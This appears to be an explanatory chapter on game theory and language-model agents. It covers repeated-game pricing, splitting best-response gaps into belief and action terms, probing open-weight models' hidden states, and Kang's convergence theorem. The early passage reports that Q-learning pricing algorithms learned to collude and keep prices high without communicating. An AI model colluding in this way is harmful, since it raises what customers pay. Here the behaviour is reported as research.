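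When the firms compete every week, a high price can become a best response. For example, a "conditional" policy charges the high price until the rival undercuts it, charges the low price for two weeks as punishment, and then returns to the high price. If a firm values each week's profit at 95 percent of the previous week's, undercutting gains 1 immediately but loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, over the next two weeks, so it is less profitable than keeping the high price.

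| Firm 1's policy | Firm 2's policy | Total profits | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Always low | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 |
| Conditional | Conditional | 40 and 40 | 0 and 0 |
| Conditional | Always low | 13 and 34 | 7 and 6 |

Two conditional firms earn twice as much as two firms that always charge the low price, though both pairs are in equilibrium. If each firm uses a policy from a different equilibrium, either could gain by switching, as with the drivers.

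Learning algorithms can find policies like the conditional one by themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. This method estimates the long-term profit from each price in each situation and updates its estimates after every round. The firms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate.

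The threat of punishment kept prices high. When one firm cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then the algorithms gradually returned to cooperation. Calvano and colleagues found similar behavior when they gave firms different costs or demand, changed the number of firms, or added several kinds of uncertainty.

One can test whether such a policy is individually rational by freezing one firm's algorithm and calculating the other firm's best response to it. In the example above, the test gives a gap of zero for both the competitive pair and the high-price pair, so a regulator cannot use it to tell which of the two has emerged.

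The test also doesn't measure effects on people outside the game. Customers pay more when both firms charge the high price, but no gap includes their losses because they are not players. Even the firms can be worse off with a gap of zero. In the single-week game, both have a gap of zero when they charge the low price, although both would earn more if they could commit to the high one.

Many games therefore need a separate account of equilibrium selection, which is the question of which equilibrium the players reach and why. Kang's theorem shows that language-model agents can learn to play close to an equilibrium in a repeated game, but it does not by itself establish whether they would end up charging high or low prices.

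Training time limits what simulated markets can show about real ones. Suppose two firms each choose from ten prices and react to both firms' last prices. There are 100 possible situations with ten choices in each, so a Q-learning program has 1,000 estimates to learn. Trying each price 100 times in every situation would take 100,000 rounds, or about 274 years at one price change per day. With hourly changes, it would still take more than 11 years.

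A firm could avoid this delay by training its algorithm in a simulation before using it. But the algorithm would then have learned to cooperate with a simulated rival, and a real competitor might follow a different policy. If the competitor always charges the low price, as in the last row of the table, the firm repeatedly tries to restore high prices and earns less than it would by competing from the start.

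## Experiments that compare actions with an agent's own beliefs

A player can have a best-response gap because it mispredicts its opponent, or because it predicts the opponent well and then chooses a poor action. Match results and exploitability scores do not distinguish between these causes. Researchers have begun to separate them in language models by estimating a model's beliefs about its opponent and comparing them with its actions.

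### Splitting the gap

Let π₂ be the opponent's true policy, and let b₁ be a best response to it, as before. Let c₁ be a best response to the policy that player 1 believes the opponent is using. Adding and subtracting what c₁ earns against the true opponent gives

gap₁ = [u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(c₁, π₂)] + [u₁(c₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)]

The first bracket is the belief term, which is the cost of responding perfectly to a mistaken belief. It is never negative, because nothing earns more than b₁ against the true opponent. The second bracket is the action term, which is the cost of not playing the best response to the belief. (If several policies are best responses to the belief, the split can depend on which one we choose as c₁.)

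Suppose player 1 earns 1 for matching the opponent's action and 0 otherwise. The opponent plays A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, so playing A earns player 1 an average of 0.7 and playing B earns an average of 0.3.

| Player 1's belief about how often the opponent plays A | Player 1's action | Belief term | Action term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
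| 20% | B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20% | A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 20% | A or B at random | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A belief of 60 percent is inaccurate but doesn't lower the player's payoff, because A is still the best response. A belief of 20 percent makes B look better, so a player who acts on it loses 0.4.

The action term is negative when a player gains by ignoring a false belief. A player who holds the 20 percent belief and plays A anyway has a gap of zero, because its two errors cancel. It still responds irrationally to its own belief, since it expects a payoff of 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B.

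A test can detect this by comparing the action with the agent's belief rather than with the opponent's actual play. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes such a test. A judge extracts the opponent action that a language model predicts, and the model passes if no other action would earn more against that prediction. If the model mentions several possible opponent actions, the test weights them by the likelihood phrases in the model's answer. The player who got lucky with A would fail this test, and the player who lost 0.4 by acting on its false belief would pass.

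### Reading beliefs from language models

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These are open-weight models, so researchers can inspect their internal calculations as well as their answers.

The models played three kinds of game. The first was matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent uses the same probabilities in every round. The second was a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, in which four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, does not know the word and tries to blend in.

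Sobotka and colleagues estimated a language model's beliefs in two ways. First, they recorded its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent its input internally, just before it chose an action. They trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the truth (in poker, for example, an opponent's card) from these numbers, and tested it on games not used in training. Second, they asked the model directly, for example, which card it thought the opponent had.

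The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers could not use an ordinary probe for the word, so they compared the model's hidden states with its internal representation of each possible word.

### Payoffs the models missed

Sobotka and colleagues used 1,000 matrix games with two actions to measure how much payoff the model lost through poor actions. They calculated the best response to the opponent's strategy as decoded by the probe, and compared its average payoff against the true opponent with that of the model's own policy. The best response earned more in about 95 percent of games, making the action term positive in those games.

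This percentage counts small gains as well as large ones. In the matching example, a model that played A with 99 percent probability would have a gap of only 0.004, but its game would still count as one it could have played better. But replacing each model's probabilities with its most likely action did not change the conclusion, so the losses were not just a result of slight randomness.

Llama's play covered 34.4 percent of the distance between random play and the best possible play. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama fell 65.6 points short, with about 63 points coming from the action term and 2.5 from the belief term.

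One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The preference for A persisted even when the prompt listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

Some of these errors may have nothing to do with beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of two-action games, one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In an example prompt from Sobotka and colleagues, the model's payoff for B is 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent, while its payoff for A is 4.2 or 4.4. No belief about the opponent could justify choosing A, so a model that chooses it has failed to compare the payoffs.

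### GPT-5.4 mini

OpenAI does not give outside researchers access to the hidden states of GPT-5.4 mini, so Sobotka and colleagues used its stated beliefs. A best response to those beliefs would have improved the model's payoff in 8.5 percent of trials with two actions per player and 28.1 percent of trials with three. With 300 trials, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the gap between beliefs and actions is narrowing in newer models in the simplest games, but widens again in slightly larger ones. This may be partly because beliefs matter more often in larger games. With random payoffs, a player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does in one in two games when each player has two actions, but in only one in nine when each has three. A model that could spot such an action but was poor at using beliefs would therefore do worse in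 the larger games.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out their reasoning before answering and mostly avoided the letter bias. The published payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it does not show how much the reasoning models lost by acting against their beliefs.

### Does the probe find a belief?

A probe can extract information that the model never uses. Similarly, a person might remember every move an opponent has made without ever counting how many times the opponent played move A. A statistician could calculate the frequency of A from that person's memory, but it would be odd to call the result the person's belief.

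Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training a linear formula on the payoffs and past actions alone, without the language model. The formula did no better than chance at predicting the game's equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did well above chance. This suggests that the language model itself had computed some information about the equilibrium and the opponent's type.

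But the formula estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because that strategy is close to the frequency of each past action. The 95 percent result relies on this strategy estimate, so it may show only that counting the opponent's past actions and responding to the totals would beat the models. The models would still be failing to use the available information, but this is weaker evidence that they acted against something they believed.

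A more direct test is to change the supposed belief and see whether the action changes. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's hidden states in the direction the probe associated with a particular belief, then compared the resulting action probabilities with those the model produced when the belief was true. In the matrix games, the shift moved the probabilities toward these target probabilities in around 70 percent of trials, versus 50 percent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

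These weak effects could mean that the models hold accurate beliefs but act on them poorly. They could also mean that the actions depend on some other representation, which the probe only partly captures. Another result fits the second explanation. Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time in the version where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, more often than in the versions where the type was easier to decode. It may have worked directly from the payoffs and past actions without identifying the type.

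Sobotka and colleagues reply that they define a belief as the most accurate estimate a linear probe can read from the hidden states when the model chooses an action, whether or not the model uses that estimate. Every later part of the model begins by applying a linear calculation to those states, so it can access this information. On either explanation, the model could have earned more from information it already had.

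The reply supports the practical conclusion that the models could play better without learning anything new about their opponents. It does not establish whether the models are irrational by the standard of decision theory, which concerns the beliefs an agent holds rather than those an observer could extract from it.

### Are stated beliefs more reliable?

Asking a model what it believes avoids the probe, but Sobotka and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. In their own experiments, they also asked about beliefs instead of asking for an action, so a model might have worked out an estimate only because they asked for one.

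The open-weight models also failed to act optimally on their stated beliefs, which makes the finding more convincing because it does not depend on the probe alone. But neither method shows which belief, if any, produced the action.

Written reasoning may link actions to beliefs more closely. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compares a model's actions with what its reasoning implied about the opponent's strategy. In most of the games, a model that identified its opponent correctly was more likely to choose the best action. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the model was wrong about the opponent in almost half the rounds, but it learned to cooperate when it was right. When defecting was the best response, mistakes about the opponent's strategy mattered little, because the model already preferred to defect when unsure.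 This matches the worked example, where a false belief lowers the payoff only if it changes the best response.

Researchers can also use games with no hidden information. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested language models on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move in 88 percent of the positions where the choice mattered. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, but each lost all ten games of Connect Four against a moderately strong search program. These results suggest that models choose poor actions even when there are no hidden facts to infer, although a player might justify a risky move by expecting a weak opponent.

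### When updating beliefs leads to equilibrium

If an agent's predictions become accurate and it responds well to them, both terms of its gap should shrink. Kang's convergence theorem for repeated games makes this idea precise. Under the theorem, the agent can pick one possible opponent strategy at random, according to the probability it gives each one, and play a best response to that strategy instead of calculating a best response to all its beliefs at once.

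Let pₖ be the probability the agent gives to strategy k, and scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Kang proves that picking a single strategy costs the agent, by its own beliefs, at most

1 − sum over k of pₖ²

If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. This limit falls to zero as the agent becomes certain. Remaining uncertainty is harmless if the strategies still under consideration require the same decisions.

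The result for agents that choose in this way depends on several assumptions:

- The agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies, and the true one is on the list with a probability above zero.
- As play continues, the agent's probability moves entirely to strategies that present it with the same decision problem as the true one.
- The agent carries out the plan it has selected.
- At least one player has a fixed action that earns no less than the player's minmax payoff, even when the others choose whichever best response hurts that player most. The minmax payoff is the lowest average to which the others can hold the player. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition, because paper beats a player who is known to choose rock.

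The requirement that the true strategy be on the list is hard to meet, because a strategy here is a complete rule for responding to any history of play. If the opponent is also learning, the list must include a rule that describes how it learns.

Under these assumptions, the agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium along the path of play, but the theorem does not specify how many rounds this takes.

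Kang tested the idea by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five repeated games. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect it from the opponent. The model then named a likely opponent strategy, and a separate procedure simulated candidate responses and picked the one with the highest payoff. In rounds 190 to 200, the players followed the cooperative path at least 99.5 percent of the time in every game. When the model instead chose actions directly, or predicted only the opponent's next move and responded to it, it never followed that path.

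The experiment shows that a language model can supply beliefs good enough for a planning procedure to use. It didn't test whether the model would act well on those beliefs by itself, because the procedure turned them into actions, which is the step where Sobotka and colleagues found their models weakest.

Their results also raise doubts about the updating step. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, which play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each play of A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct updates in the matrix games had fallen to less than half its initial value.

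An agent whose updates are too small can still converge. If it always changes its log-odds by half the correct amount, it needs about twice as much evidence but eventually becomes certain. If the fraction halves every round, the total change stays limited, and the agent can remain unsure forever. A decline in the fraction over the first ten rounds is consistent with either outcome.
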